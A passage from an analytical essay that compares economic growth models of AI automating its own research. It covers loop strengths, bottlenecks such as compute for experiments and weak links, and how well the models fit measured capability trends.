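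Davidson and colleagues ran a simulation based on trends in AI progress to estimate timing. In the simulation, output reaches infinity within six years if software research is fully automated and other sectors are 5 per cent automated. The loop strengths in this case are 1 for software, 0.25 for hardware and less than 0.1 for everything else, for a total of about 1.3.

A simplified version with only software and hardware shows how this happens. Suppose λ is 1 in both fields, the number of chips is fixed, and software initially triples each year while hardware improves at 35 per cent a year. Because r is 1 for software, its growth rate is proportional to hardware quality. Better software in turn slightly increases hardware research.

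| Year | Software gain if it just triples every year | Software gain with feedback | Hardware gain with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3-fold | 4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 3 | 27-fold | 370-fold | 3-fold |
| 5 | 243-fold | 15 million-fold | 8-fold |
| 6 | 729-fold | 2.5 trillion-fold | 16-fold |

In this version, the model reaches infinity a little after year seven, and automating part of the remaining research and production would make this happen sooner. The feedback from software to hardware is weak, since a thousandfold gain in software increases hardware research effort by only about 40 per cent. But the process was already on the borderline, so this is enough to tip it into runaway growth. Nearly all of the gain comes in the last two years.

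By the sixth year, software would have passed the middle of Davidson and Houlden's range for its ultimate limit. The comparison is rough because the two papers measure software differently, but a limit anywhere near that range would stop the process before the singularity. The six-year date is better read as the point by which the model must have stopped working, though the fast growth before then could still be real.

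### Is the loop strong enough now?

The models above describe a degree of automation that AI companies haven't reached. Cunningham and colleagues try to measure how strong the feedback already is. They draw AI progress as a diagram in which arrows connect each quantity to the ones it affects. Each arrow has an *elasticity*, the percentage change in the second quantity caused by a 1 per cent change in the first. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it.

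The main loop runs from algorithmic efficiency to AI capability, from capability to research effort, and from effort back to efficiency. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency then goes around the loop in three steps:

1. It raises the best system's score by about 0.065 points.
2. If each point raises research effort by x per cent, effort rises by 0.065 × x per cent.
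3. With r = 1, efficiency eventually rises by the same percentage as effort.

If x is above about 15, the original 1 per cent leads to more than 1 per cent of further improvement, and the acceleration sustains itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 raised its research productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

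There is almost no direct evidence on x. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate it from the 16-point difference between Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. They assume that AI had no clear effect on research productivity then. More recently, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 per cent per point, because 1.09^16 is about 4.

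The strength of the loop is then about 0.56, and it would have to be above 1 for acceleration to sustain itself. To reach 1, research effort would have had to rise almost 12-fold over those 16 points, rather than fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress wasn't accelerating in a self-sustaining way over this period, but that the feedback appears to be getting stronger.

Several inputs could change that conclusion. The table shows the loop's strength under different assumptions about how much AI has increased research effort and under two estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. Research effort triples each year in both cases.

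| Effect of AI on research effort over the 16 points | Increase per point | Loop strength if efficiency triples each year | Loop strength if efficiency rises 10-fold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 9% | 0.56 | 1.2 |
| 2-fold | 4% | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4-fold for labour, which is a third of research | 3% | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| 4-fold, all of it in the last 8 points | 19% | 1.1 | 2.4 |

The result in the first row depends heavily on r. If efficiency improves 10-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls from 15 per cent per point to about 7, so the same 9 per cent is above it.

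The fourfold gain is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues say so, and they cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4-fold to 2-fold. People's reports of their own productivity are unreliable. An earlier METR experiment found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. The fourfold figure also comes from the documentation for a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so it doesn't correspond exactly to the 16 points.

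Even an accurate figure for staff productivity would overstate the effect on research, because research also needs computing for experiments. Researchers' salaries make up roughly a third of training costs. If labour accounts for the same share of research effort, a fourfold gain in staff productivity multiplies research effort by the cube root of four, or about 1.6. This correction alone brings the loop far below the threshold, even with the higher estimate of r.

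The last row, by contrast, gives a reason why the 9 per cent figure may be too low. It is an average since early 2025, but the condition depends on what one more point of capability adds today. If the earliest coding agents added little and most of the gain came from recent models, the current figure could be twice the average, which would put the loop above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to grow in this way. They point out that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

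The estimate of 0.065 points is also uncertain. It comes from comparing AI systems' scores with the computing used to train them, on the assumption that better algorithms raise scores just as more computing does. If the systems trained with more computing also had better algorithms, the comparison attributes some of the algorithms' effect to computing. The true figure would then be lower and the threshold higher.

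Cunningham and colleagues suggest a second way of estimating x, which avoids surveys. Research on the trade-off between training a better model and running an existing one for longer implies that one point of capability is worth roughly 15 to 30 per cent more AI labour. Multiplying this figure by the share of research spending used to run AI systems gives an estimate of x. At 30 per cent, that share would have to be about half for the loop to reach the threshold, and at 15 per cent even the whole research budget wouldn't quite be enough. Cunningham and colleagues think the share is probably still low. The trade-off research dates from 2023, so it may not fit current models.

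### Why the verdicts differ

The results seem to conflict largely because they apply to different stages of automation. Chan and colleagues, and Davidson and Houlden, ask what would happen once AI does all AI research. Cunningham and colleagues ask about the present, when AI does only part of it. Chan and colleagues cite Cunningham and colleagues' result with approval, and write that the gains from automation haven't yet reached the threshold but are probably approaching it.

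The two groups also disagree about r. Cunningham and colleagues use 1, which would leave fully automated software research on the borderline if effort grew in step with A. Chan and colleagues use 1.4, which under the same assumption gives a tenfold speed-up in 17 months. The higher value relies on counts of papers' authors, and neither estimate is precise enough to rule out the other.

The papers also include different feedback loops. Davidson and colleagues' model can explode with r = 1 for software because hardware research and investment add to the total feedback. Cunningham and colleagues describe similar economic loops but leave them out of their calculation, partly because these loops work more slowly. Including them would require five more elasticities, such as how much a gain in capability raises economic output, and there is little evidence on some of these. Their estimate of 0.56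 therefore covers only the software loop. AI companies already use their growing revenue and investment to buy more computing, so the total feedback is stronger than 0.56 implies, by an unknown amount.

The four studies are not fully independent. Tom Davidson is an author of three, and Basil Halperin and Anton Korinek are each an author of two. All four use versions of the same idea production function and draw on a small set of estimates, many from Epoch AI. An error in that shared material, such as crediting algorithms with gains that came from growth in computing, would bias all of the results in the same direction.

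## What could hold the feedback back?

Most models in the last section treat research effort as a single quantity that AI can multiply. But a research project needs several inputs, including ideas, code and computing for experiments, and plenty of one may not make up for a shortage of another. How much a shortage matters depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily one input can replace another.

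Suppose that research effort R depends equally on labour L, meaning thinking and coding by people or AI, and on experiments E. Both start at 1. The standard formula is

R = (½ · L^s + ½ · E^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of L × E. The table shows what happens if AI multiplies labour while the number of experiments stays the same.

| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Research effort with 10,000 times the labour |
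|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 |

When σ is below 1, economists call the inputs complements, and research effort has a ceiling. At σ = 0.5, adding labour can at most double research effort. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes and there is no ceiling.

### Weak links

In 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI. Their model divides the work of producing goods and ideas into many tasks. People do some of them, machines do the rest, and automation moves tasks from people to machines.

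If a research project takes ten days, with five spent on coding and five on people deciding what to test, AI that makes coding 100 times faster would cut it to 5.05 days. Making coding another 100 times faster would shorten the project by less than 1 per cent, because people's decisions would already take up 99 per cent of the time. This is the Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol. When tasks can't replace one another, the ones that improve slowly increasingly determine the total. According to Tadepalli, this is why Aghion and his co-authors emphasised full automation as the condition for explosive growth.

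The same thing can happen inside an algorithm. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process whose total compute is the sum of the compute used by its two parts. If AI can improve only one part, progress speeds up for a while and then stalls, a pattern they call a growth spurt. Some parts are also close to a natural limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

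Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, calculated the maximum speed-up for a laboratory that can move money between tasks. About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. If all of that third pays for machines, the machines become infinitely productive, and σ is 0.5, then machine tasks take no time and research becomes 1.5 times as fast. Spending the freed money on people makes it 1.5 times as fast again, so the total gain is only 2.25-fold.

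The ceiling rises steeply if AI also takes over tasks that people do now.

| Share of people's tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25-fold |
| 25% | 4-fold |
| 50% | 9-fold |
| 90% | 225-fold |

A tenfold speed-up therefore requires AI to take over slightly more than half of people's tasks, however good it is at them. The σ of 0.5 is close to the median estimate in an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. But that estimate describes how different people's contributions combine, and AI may combine with people differently. Benjamin Jones also expects the ceiling to be much higher in mathematics or software design, where nearly all of the work is thinking, than in particle physics or drug development.

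In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) calls the slow tasks weak links and argues that economic growth will accelerate only after AI has automated the vast majority of them. Jones points out that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive.

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti fit a model of weak links to US data. They find that machines' productivity on individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation's main benefit is therefore to move work from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. Automation accounts for around half of past growth, according to a summary of their work in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026).

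Jones and Tonetti's forecasts depend heavily on how quickly automation spreads. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites figures from their paper in which output is 4 per cent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 per cent, mainly because of earlier automation than Jones and Tonetti assume.

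These forecasts cover the whole economy, where many tasks are physical. AI research is mostly digital, so the hardest input to replace may be the computing power needed for experiments.

### Can researchers replace experiments?

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ between research labour and computing at AI companies. Its value changes the condition for a software intelligence explosion:

- If σ is above 1, the condition is r > 1, as in the simple model.
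- If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight in research must be above 1. With a weight of one third, r would have to be above 3.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, just as when people do all the research. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

The estimate of σ comes from how companies respond to prices. If pay doubles relative to the price of computing, and companies then use four times as much computing per researcher, σ is 2. If they use only 1.4 times as much, σ is 0.5. The data consist of 27 observations from four companies between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They include staff numbers, pay and the rental price of chips.

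The first version of the calculation uses the total amount of research computing as the second input. This gives a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so labour could replace computing fairly easily. The second version instead uses the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models, which gives a σ of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour would be useless without extra experiments.

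The two versions give different results because computing got cheaper while the largest models got bigger. The price of a single calculation fell sharply relative to researchers' pay, and companies bought far more computing per researcher, which looks like substituting computing for researchers. But the largest training runs grew so fast that the price of one experiment near that scale rose faster than pay. Companies still spent a growing share of their research budgets on computing, probably because they couldn't replace those experiments with more researchers.

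The second estimate has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing. The exact fraction doesn't matter, but keeping it constant means every company could run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year. Substitution is hard to detect with a regression when one of the inputs never varies. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

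The first estimate is also uncertain. It falls from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold, when the price of computing is calculated differently. Using only data from 2020 onwards gives 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67. In a passage quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Epoch AI argues that there is no good estimate for AI research, so the complementarity common elsewhere in the economy should inform our expectations.

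Developers could get around a shortage of large experiments by learning from small ones. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is informative enough, the same amount of computing can run 1,000 times as many tests. But this is a one-off gain. Better algorithms don't increase the number of near-frontier tests either, because they reduce the computing needed for the test and the full-scale run in the same proportion. To escape the bottleneck, AI would have to keep getting better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments.

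Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales in some cases, and that more research might improve these extrapolations. They also accept that researchers may learn little from small experiments about what works at ever larger scales. The elasticity, σ, could also change over time. In an online comment, Whitfill suggests that if σ started above 1 and later fell below it, AI progress might accelerate for a while and then fizzle out.

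### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli asks when AI labour can replace human labour, using a model that leaves out experiments. The model applies the task model of Aghion and his co-authors to AI research, with σ below 1, a fixed number of researchers and a fixed stock of computing for running AI. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. *Efficiency* is how much work AI does per unit of computing on those tasks. Tadepalli assumes that quality and quantity are interchangeable within a task, so doing an already automated task better counts as an efficiency gain.

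If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck. Write H for the share of tasks that only people can do. Even with unlimited AI labour on all the other tasks, research effort can't exceed what people could do alone multiplied by

H^(−1/(1−σ))

Tadepalli's central value for σ is 0.61, taken from an economic model of automation. At that value, the ceiling rises only as H falls. It is about six times what people could do alone when H is 50 per cent, about 370 times when H is 10 per cent, and about 134,000 times when H is 1 per cent.

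If only capability improves, AI labour becomes the bottleneck. A company with 100 researchers and enough computing to run the equivalent of 1,000 more could not exceed the total effort of 1,100 researchers, however many tasks AI learned to do, because automating more tasks would spread the same computing more thinly. Ideas keep getting harder to find, so a fixed workforce can't even maintain a steady rate of growth.

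An explosion therefore requires both returns below to be above 1:

- The *efficiency return* is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. This is the usual r, applied to running AI rather than training it.
- The *capability return* is the number of times the human ceiling doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

The lower of the two determines whether growth eventually accelerates and how strongly. Acceleration doesn't require full automation. In the model, people always have some tasks left, but their share can shrink fast enough for the ceiling to keep rising ahead of demand.

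### From task lengths to automation

Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks and which of them AI can do, so Tadepalli uses time horizons to estimate how fast capability grows. The conversion has three steps:

1. Rank tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Assume that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer.
2. Estimate how working time is divided between short and long tasks. In a set of METR's tasks that people had completed, the share of working time in tasks longer than T hours falls roughly as T^(−1.31) once T is above four.
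3. Combine the two. Each doubling of the horizon multiplies the share of work left to people by 2^(−1.31), or 0.40.

Tasks longer than eight hours make up about 37 per cent of the working time in METR's tasks, so people would still do that share of the work if AI had an eight-hour horizon. By the same rule, they would do about 15 per cent with a 16-hour horizon and 6 per cent with a 32-hour horizon.

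The rest of the calculation uses continuously compounded growth rates. Time horizons have recently grown at a rate of 1.93 a year, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software. Multiplying by the exponent of 1.31 gives the rate at which the human-only share shrinks:

1.93 × 0.46 × 1.31 = 1.16

Dividing this by 1 − σ, or 0.39, gives the growth rate of the human ceiling, about 3 a year. Research staff have grown at about 0.86 a year. The capability return is the ratio of the first rate to the second, which Tadepalli gives as 3.45.

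The efficiency return is 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07. The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to the fall in the computing needed to run a model that achieves a given score on graduate-level science questions. The other half goes to three measures of training efficiency, which is easier to measure but less relevant to the number of AI researchers a company can run.

The exponent of 1.31 comes from only 15 tasks longer than four hours, which weakens the case for a capability return that looks comfortably high. None of the tasks took longer than 18.5 hours, so the conversion extrapolates to longer tasks, which is where the remaining human work would be. With tasks longer than one hour, the same method gives an exponent of 0.52 and a capability return of about 1.4. METR also designed or selected these tasks to test AI, and company research may include more long projects.

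The efficiency return is barely high enough to sustain the feedback. Tadepalli counts only staff as research effort. Including computing for experiments raises the growth of effort to about 1.15 a year, which lowers the efficiency return to 0.8.

### What the 49 per cent means

To see how much these uncertainties matter, Tadepalli drew the six inputs at random from ranges of plausible values, 200,000 times.

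| Returns above 1 | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both (a software intelligence explosion) | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

The 49 per cent isn't the probability of an explosion. Tadepalli chose the ranges to cover published estimates, which are noisy and describe past AI development. Equally reasonable ranges could change the result considerably. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

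Every draw also assumes the model is right. The model leaves out the computing needed for experiments, which could prevent an explosion even when both returns are high. It also leaves out full automation and AI with better research judgement than any person, either of which could make an explosion more likely. A probability of an explosion would have to include the chance that each omission matters.

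In the simulation, efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of draws, which makes it the more likely obstacle. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove about 45 per cent of the uncertainty over whether an explosion occurs, while learning all five other inputs would remove only 24 per cent.

### Picking the low apples

AI may also run out of discoveries within its reach. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all the apples, but slowly. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, are fast and cheap but can reach only the apples below a certain height.

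Suppose agents can reach the lowest 60 per cent of the apples, and people have already picked half of the apples at every height. The agents quickly pick the remaining low ones, which are 30 per cent of the original total. The last 20 per cent are out of their reach, so a second team of equally capable agents would find nothing to pick. People then go back to picking the same percentage of the remaining apples each week as before, so the agents have moved progress forward once without changing its later pace.

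In the simple model from the last section, AI labour instead adds to research effort for as long as it runs. That model represents technology as a single number, A, so it can't distinguish a tree with only high apples left from one with apples at every height. Cunningham and Shetty track low and high apples separately.

The difference also affects how we measure agents. An agent might achieve as much as a person does in a week, but running it twice doesn't produce two weeks' worth of progress. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that in March 2026, agents working on optimisation problems were worth between a week and a month of professional work, and that further progress required better agents or better software around them.

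Part of the evidence comes from a public contest to train a model to GPT-2's accuracy as quickly as possible. Between May 2024 and early 2026, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. One human invention, a new method for adjusting the network during training, saved 21 per cent. Two contributions from AI systems saved about 1 per cent each by applying standard programming techniques. In a separate experiment, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent try about 700 changes to a small model's training over two days. About 20 of them worked, and together they made training about 11 per cent faster. Karpathy had missed all 20 or so but didn't consider them ground-breaking.

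Agents have improved since then. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26 per cent of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 per cent in March. They also note that GPT-6 still failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete.

Each new generation of agents can reach higher branches, so the model implies that progress comes in jumps. Total progress could still look smooth, since companies release models often and human discoveries create new opportunities for agents. When the apples are improvements to AI itself, picking them also makes the next generation taller. This process sustains itself if there are enough apples just above the agents' current reach. That requires each doubling of the agents' time horizon to lead to more than one doubling in the next generation.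 Cunningham and Shetty describe this part of the model as a proof of concept and have no measurement of how many apples there are at each height.

The number probably differs between parts of AI development. Agents can test a new prompt in minutes, but testing a change to pretraining may need a long and expensive run. Cunningham and Shetty therefore expect agents to find relatively more improvements in how people use a finished model than in pretraining.

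### Data and time

A shortage of training data could also limit capability. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful examples for AI that is better than they are.

Developers have found a way around a shortage of data in mathematics and programming, where a model can make many attempts and learn from the ones that pass an automatic check. Much of AI research is similar, because an agent can change a training program and measure whether it runs faster. In biology, the check may be a slow and costly laboratory experiment. A shortage of data might therefore leave the software feedback intact while AI improves more slowly at other work.

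Time is harder to replace. A large training run can take three months or more, which allows about four generations of models a year. For AI to make ten years of progress in one year, each generation would have to improve on the last by as much as AI now improves in two and a half years.

Shorter training runs would allow more generations of models, but on fixed hardware a one-week run does only about a twelfth of the computation of a 12-week run. Training would have to become 12 times as efficient for the shorter run to produce an equally capable model. If efficiency keeps tripling each year, that would take more than two years. Developers can also keep improving one model through further training, which takes less time than starting again. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either approach can go, and that there is no direct evidence on how much long processes would slow an explosion.

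### Can automation outrun the bottlenecks?

One reply to the weak-links argument is that slow tasks hold back total output only while they remain unautomated. Chan and colleagues cite a finding by Davidson and colleagues that fast enough automation of software and hardware research could in principle lead to an explosion despite remaining bottlenecks.

Tadepalli's formula for the ceiling shows how this could work. If σ is 0.5, halving the share of tasks that only people can do raises the ceiling fourfold. If that share halves every year, from 40 per cent to 20, 10 and 5, the ceiling rises fourfold every year even though some tasks still need people. The bottleneck then doesn't stop the acceleration if AI labour also grows fast enough. If automation stalls with 5 per cent of tasks left, research effort can't exceed 400 times what people could do alone, which would rule out endless acceleration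 but still allow a very large speed-up.

The reply therefore depends on whether automation continues at the same pace through the hardest tasks. Charles Jones's example of the desktop computer gives a reason for doubt, because computers became enormously better at some tasks while people still did most of the others. But computers in the 1970s could do only a narrow range of tasks, and the range that AI can do is growing quickly. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that there are no data on which research tasks will stay difficult to automate or how much those tasks would hold back progress.

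Faster automation of research tasks also doesn't remove bottlenecks that aren't tasks, such as a limited supply of chips. If useful experiments have to be close to full scale and the number of chips is fixed, AI that does every research task still can't run more experiments. More chips would help, but the feedback would then be limited by how fast hardware grows rather than how fast software improves.

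## How have the models fared against measured AI capability?

The models disagree about whether AI progress should hold steady, speed up or stall, and several years of capability data now exist to compare them with. The data cover a period when AI companies' spending grew enormously and AI began to do part of the research, both conditions the models are meant to describe.

### What each model predicts

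The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises by roughly the same number of points each time training compute is multiplied by a given factor, and better algorithms act like more compute. If compute grows exponentially and algorithms improve exponentially, the index rises in a straight line. Time horizons behave similarly when plotted on a logarithmic scale. The table shows how the line should look under each model. Outside inputs are the staff and compute that developers add, as opposed to the work AI does.

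| Model | Outside inputs grow steadily | Outside inputs stall |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-endogenous growth | Straight line | Flattens gradually |
| Trial and error | Straight line, perhaps with steps | Flattens gradually |
| Recombination with no limit on testing | Almost flat, then almost vertical | The same |
| AI feedback, loop strength below 1 | Straight line, steeper than without feedback | Flattens more slowly |
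| AI feedback, loop strength above 1 | Curves upwards | Still curves upwards |
| Weak links | Steepens, then straightens | Steepens, then flattens |

If outside inputs start to grow faster, the line steepens in every model except unlimited recombination, where inputs play no part.

Feedback below the threshold can still have a large effect. Suppose growth in staff and computing would by itself add 10 points a year, and the loop strength is 0.5. Those 10 points lead to another 5, which lead to another 2.5, and so on, for a total of 20 points a year. A constant loop strength below 1 eventually multiplies the pace of progress by 1/(1 − loop strength). AI could therefore double the pace of its own development, and keep it doubled, without an explosion.

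### Why a good fit proves little

Nordhaus's objection to experience curves applies here too. Because inputs and capability have grown together, an equation that links them will usually fit well, but so will a straight trend line. A growth model is useful for forecasting only if it predicts something that we couldn't predict by extending the trend line.

A fair test would have four parts:

1. Estimate the model's parameters from data before some date, or from another field.
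2. Put in the research effort that developers actually made after that date, so that a bad forecast of spending doesn't count against the model.
3. Compare the model's errors with those of a straight line drawn on the same date.
4. Include a period in which research effort changed pace.

Data on inputs are the hardest to get. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their research AI does and how they allocate their computing power. It includes Anthropic's own figures for one point in time, but testing a growth model would require figures from more than one company over several years.

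Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a proper forecasting test, although it predicts capability from dates alone, without using inputs. It compares eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, on four measures of capability. It fits each curve to the early data, scores its predictions for the next six months, then adds one more observation and repeats.

On three of the four measures (the ECI, time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks), the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary language models and one for *reasoning models*, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several curves that bend upwards did almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a precise growth rate.

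The two-line forecast also benefits from hindsight. Someone making forecasts in early 2024 wouldn't have known that reasoning models were coming, or that they would need a separate line.

The fourth measure, an index from the benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Its tasks give models five attempts to write working code without outside tools, and developers haven't focused on training models for these conditions. The index also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

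### Two tests from 2025

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, came closer to testing a model with inputs. Their equation is

Y = B · K^0.2 · L^0.8

Y is AI output, K is the stock of computing power in the United States, L is the number of computer scientists and systems analysts, and B is a constant that sets the scale. The exponents come from income shares in American research and development firms, not from AI data. Employees receive about 80 per cent of the value these firms add, and in a competitive market an input's share of income equals its exponent.

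Computing power doubled about every two years, so with an exponent of 0.2 its contribution doubled about every ten years. The yearly numbers of AI papers and patents also doubled about every ten years. The full equation, which includes growth in staff, accounts for 88 per cent of the variation in papers and 93 per cent in patents. The fit is impressive for an equation with one adjustable number, although a series that rises fairly steadily for decades is easy to fit.

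The equation does worse at describing what AI systems can do. Douglas and Verstyuk built an index from results on 8,858 combinations of tasks and datasets, and it doubled every two and a half to three years. They suggest that K doesn't capture a shift of computing towards AI. Nvidia's revenue, for instance, rose from 3 per cent of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18 per cent in 2022. If AI's share of computing had made K double every six months, as the computing used for landmark models did, an exponent of 0.2 would make the index double every two and a half years.

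That correction works well, but Douglas and Verstyuk proposed it after seeing the gap. The index also rises when researchers introduce new benchmarks, so part of its growth reflects how much testing people do. The equation also can't represent AI that speeds up research, because it has no term for the existing level of technology. Douglas and Verstyuk leave that for later work.

In the other test, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) predicted a slowdown. Their paper, *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, treats the history of AI as three overlapping waves, each an S-shaped curve that rises fastest at its midpoint and then levels off. They fitted the curves to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023. They estimated that the current wave reached its midpoint in mid-2024 and will decline around 2035 to 2040 unless there is a fundamental breakthrough.

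Measured capability sped up instead, with the ECI beginning to rise more than twice as fast in the year that Jin and colleagues had forecast would be the fastest. This doesn't strictly refute their forecast, because they modelled the number of systems rather than how capable the systems were. Even a count of systems couldn't test the forecast yet, since on their fitted curve the yearly number of new systems would be only about 8 per cent below its peak by the end of 2026. But a count can level off while each system gets much better, so their conclusion that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future doesn't follow from the data.

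The date of the midpoint is also doubtful. The first half of an S-curve looks much like an exponential, so data that stop before the midpoint are a weak guide to when it will come. When Jin and colleagues fitted single S-curves to papers in different fields of AI, the midpoints fell mostly between 2022 and 2025, close to where the data end. They preferred the three-wave model because it fitted better than an exponential or a single S-curve, but its ten adjustable numbers gave it a large advantage. They didn't hold back later years to check its forecasts.

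### The record

| Measure | Period | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Non-reasoning models | 6 points a year |
| ECI | Since September 2024 | 14 points a year |
| Time horizon | 2019–2025 | Doubling every 196 days (3.6-fold a year) |
| Time horizon | Since 2023 | Doubling every 131 days (7-fold a year) |
| Time horizon | Estimate of November 2026 | Doubling every 3.6 months (10-fold a year) |

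The ECI rates come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. The faster rate starts with OpenAI's first reasoning models, and progress since then has been nearly linear. On 11 November 2026, Epoch AI reported a new high of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which it described as above trend.

How far the new high was above the line depends on where the line starts. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 in April 2025, and adding 14 points a year gives about 171 by November 2026. Starting from GPT-5, which scored 150 in August 2025, gives about 168. The new high was therefore three to six points above the line, or roughly three to five months ahead of it. A single score that far ahead could reflect the start of a faster trend or just one unusually good model.

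METR's original report estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, and mentioned that progress might have sped up in 2024. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the 2026 update, that suggestion relied on only six data points, but the update confirmed a faster trend.

The next drop, from 131 days to 3.6 months (about 110 days), is less certain, because 110 days is just inside the 95 per cent interval of 107 to 161 days that Tadepalli reports for the 131-day estimate. METR also had to add harder tasks, because the best public models can now do tasks that take people up to 27 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, therefore measured the latest models partly on different tasks from the earlier ones.

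*Pretraining loss* measures how badly a model predicts text before its later stages of training. OpenAI published the loss for 13 of its models, tested on code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the logarithm of the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times as fast.

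Progress sped up in 2024 as measured by the ECI, and in 2026 as measured by pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example of how much the two measures can differ. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but their ECI scores were 127 and 149, a gap of about 19 months of progress at 14 points a year. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which takes place after pretraining. A growth model that used pretraining loss to measure A would have left out the most important advance of 2024.

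### What changed in 2024?

The usual inputs don't explain why measured capability began rising faster. According to Epoch AI, the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, both before and after that change. Growth in the computing capacity of newly sold chips slowed from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since then.

The size of the gains is also hard to reconcile with a fixed relationship between computing and capability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 1 per cent more effective computing adds 0.065 points to the ECI. At that rate, fivefold annual growth in training computing should add more than 10 points a year by itself. But non-reasoning models gained only 6 points a year, including the gains from better algorithms. The comparison is rough because the samples of AI models differ, but a growth model with constant parameters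 would have trouble fitting both periods.

Developers used more reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which also used more computing to answer each question. A growth model can explain these changes afterwards as a rise in research productivity or as an input that nobody had counted, but neither explanation would have predicted them.

It is also unclear how much of the progress since then came from algorithms. Epoch AI describes AI progress as "dominated by scale", but Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and public estimates of training compute have typically been too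 high.

The disagreement matters a lot for r. The table divides the ECI's 14 points a year between computing and algorithms, using the conversion of 0.065 points for each 1 per cent.

| Yearly growth of training computing | Points from computing | Points from algorithms | Implied yearly gain in efficiency | r if research effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 14 | 8.6-fold | 2.0 |
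| 2-fold | 4.5 | 9.5 | 4.3-fold | 1.3 |
| 5-fold | 10.5 | 3.5 | 1.7-fold | 0.5 |

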